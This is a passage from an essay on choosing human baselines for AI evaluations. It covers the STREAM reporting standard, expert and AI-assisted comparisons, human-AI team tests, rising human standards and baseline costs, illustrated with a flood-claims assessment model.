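STREAM requires developers to report the participants' motivation and time spent only if they want full credit. It doesn't require them to report whether anyone measured the participants' skill before the test. Its sample text describes 15 experts with PhDs and 4 to 28 years of experience, so a developer could meet every item with people chosen by CV. The standard covers how developers report their tests, so a clearly reported baseline can still be poor.

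Leaving out the human baseline can hide an important result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to check three companies' reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, which made Gemini look better than it should have. Even so, a reader worried about weapons would learn far more from the comparison with experts than from the comparison with earlier models.

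The developer should also report the spread of results for both people and the model. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the percentage of people a system outperforms. For flood claims, an insurer would want to know how often the assessors' and the model's estimates were wrong by more than half, because a model with a better average than the assessors could still make three times as many errors of that size.

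### Professionals who use AI

The flood test so far compares the model with assessors who work without AI. If most assessors already use an AI tool, that comparison no longer reflects how they usually work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If performance is normally distributed, the average person with AI would be at about the 70th percentile of people without it. Results varied a lot between studies, but assessors who use AI will usually be harder to beat.

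Some researchers want developers to go further and test the person and the model as a team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests centaur evaluations. They argue that these tests can measure whether a model is helpful and understandable to its user, which tests of a model alone tend to miss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both work, describes a team's performance as a function of the computing budget and the minutes of human time. If a flood claims assessor using AI writes an equally good report in 30 minutes instead of 120, a comparison of quality alone would show no benefit.

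Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) add an economic argument in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They believe that benchmarks which set models against people encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and that testing people and models as teams would encourage tools that make workers more productive. Benchmarks probably do influence what developers work on. But the argument is about what developers should build, and an insurer that wants to know whether a model can handle claims alone still needs to test it alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and propose cheap tests of the model alone for screening, simulated human partners for early work on collaboration, and real people when a system is close to release.

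The main practical objections to team tests are that they are slow and expensive, and that their results depend on how good the participants are at working with AI. The second problem is serious. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people who worked on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then with a language model. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was at most 0.64. With a correlation of 0.64, only about 42% of the top tenth working alone would also be in the top tenth with AI. An insurer that wants a baseline of excellent AI-assisted assessors therefore has to screen them while they use the AI.

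A team's score can also make a model look worse than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, presumably because people sometimes overruled its correct answers. If the flood model is better than most assessors, adding an assessor may lower its score.

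This doesn't happen on every task. Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone, and that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. But the largest gains can come from the choice of tasks. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) report that AI alone solved 0.67% of their programming problems, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. They accepted a type of problem only if AI models almost always failed it, and they added tedious work that slows people down. Their results show that such problems exist, but not how common they are in a programmer's job.

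*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends measuring the person, the AI and the team separately wherever possible. For the flood model, that means adding a group of assessors who use their normal AI tool, to test whether the model beats current practice. Another group would use the new model, to test whether assessors add anything to it.

### Standards that rise over time

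A human baseline can also go out of date. Ericsson and colleagues report that the winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923, or about 3% a year. A machine that typed 100 words a minute would have beaten the champion in 1904 but lost badly in 1923. Better typewriters may explain part of the increase, but standards have also risen where equipment matters less. The winner of the 1896 Olympic marathon was only a minute faster than the qualifying time amateurs later needed for the Boston Marathon. Elite violinists now routinely play Tchaikovsky's violin concerto, which two leading violinists of his day refused to play because they thought it unplayable.

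Ericsson and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to longer, harder and better organised training. The records come from the best performers, so ordinary typists may have improved more slowly. Professionals who use AI could improve much faster than 3% a year, because a new tool can reach all of them within months. A developer should therefore state when it measured its human baseline, and test people again before claiming that a new model has overtaken today's professionals.

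### Cost and the typical worker

Elite baselines are expensive. Suppose, for simplicity, that assessors and graders all earn $60 an hour with no bonuses, that screening takes each of the 60 assessors five hours, and that a grader needs an hour to compare two reports. Three graders compare each of the 240 human reports with one of the model's, and make another 60 comparisons between the best assessors and ordinary ones. The work comes to 1,680 hours, or about $101,000. Without the screening and the elite group, it would take 900 hours and cost $54,000.

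The elite bar therefore nearly doubles the cost. A large AI company can afford another $47,000, but a university group may not, and a benchmark covering 44 occupations would need about $2.1 million more. Patwardhan and colleagues already name cost as a limitation of GDPval, which has no elite group. A developer can reduce the expense by testing the model against ordinary assessors first and recruiting the top tenth only if it wins, since a model that loses to the ordinary group doesn't need the harder comparison.

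Another objection is that employers care about the typical worker. An insurer with 200 assessors and thousands of routine claims can't hire only the best tenth of the profession, so a model that matches its average assessor at a lower price could be very useful. This is a good reason not to demand an elite baseline for every purchase, but a developer that chooses people by CV without measuring their performance doesn't know whether they are typical either. Some work also depends on the best people. If an insurer gives its largest disputed claims to three senior assessors, the average assessor is the wrong comparison for those claims.

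### Matching the bar to the decision

The table gives a suitable bar for several decisions about the flood model, and for one about weapons.

| Decision | Suitable bar |
|---|---|
| Let the model handle routine claims | Typical assessors with their usual tools, including any AI, on randomly chosen claims |
| Give the model to assessors as a tool | The same kind of assessors with and without the model, plus the model alone |
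| Use the model for the largest disputes | The senior assessors who now handle them |
| License the model to work without supervision | The minimum standard for a licensed assessor, with a limit on serious errors |
| Check a forecast about 90th-percentile professionals | The measured top tenth, on many files |
| Decide whether a model could help a novice make a weapon | Novices with and without the model, plus specialists |

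Before it sees any scores, the developer should write down the standard its model must meet and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise, a developer whose model beats the average assessor but loses to the best can decide afterwards that the average was what mattered. STREAM asks companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered this in advance.
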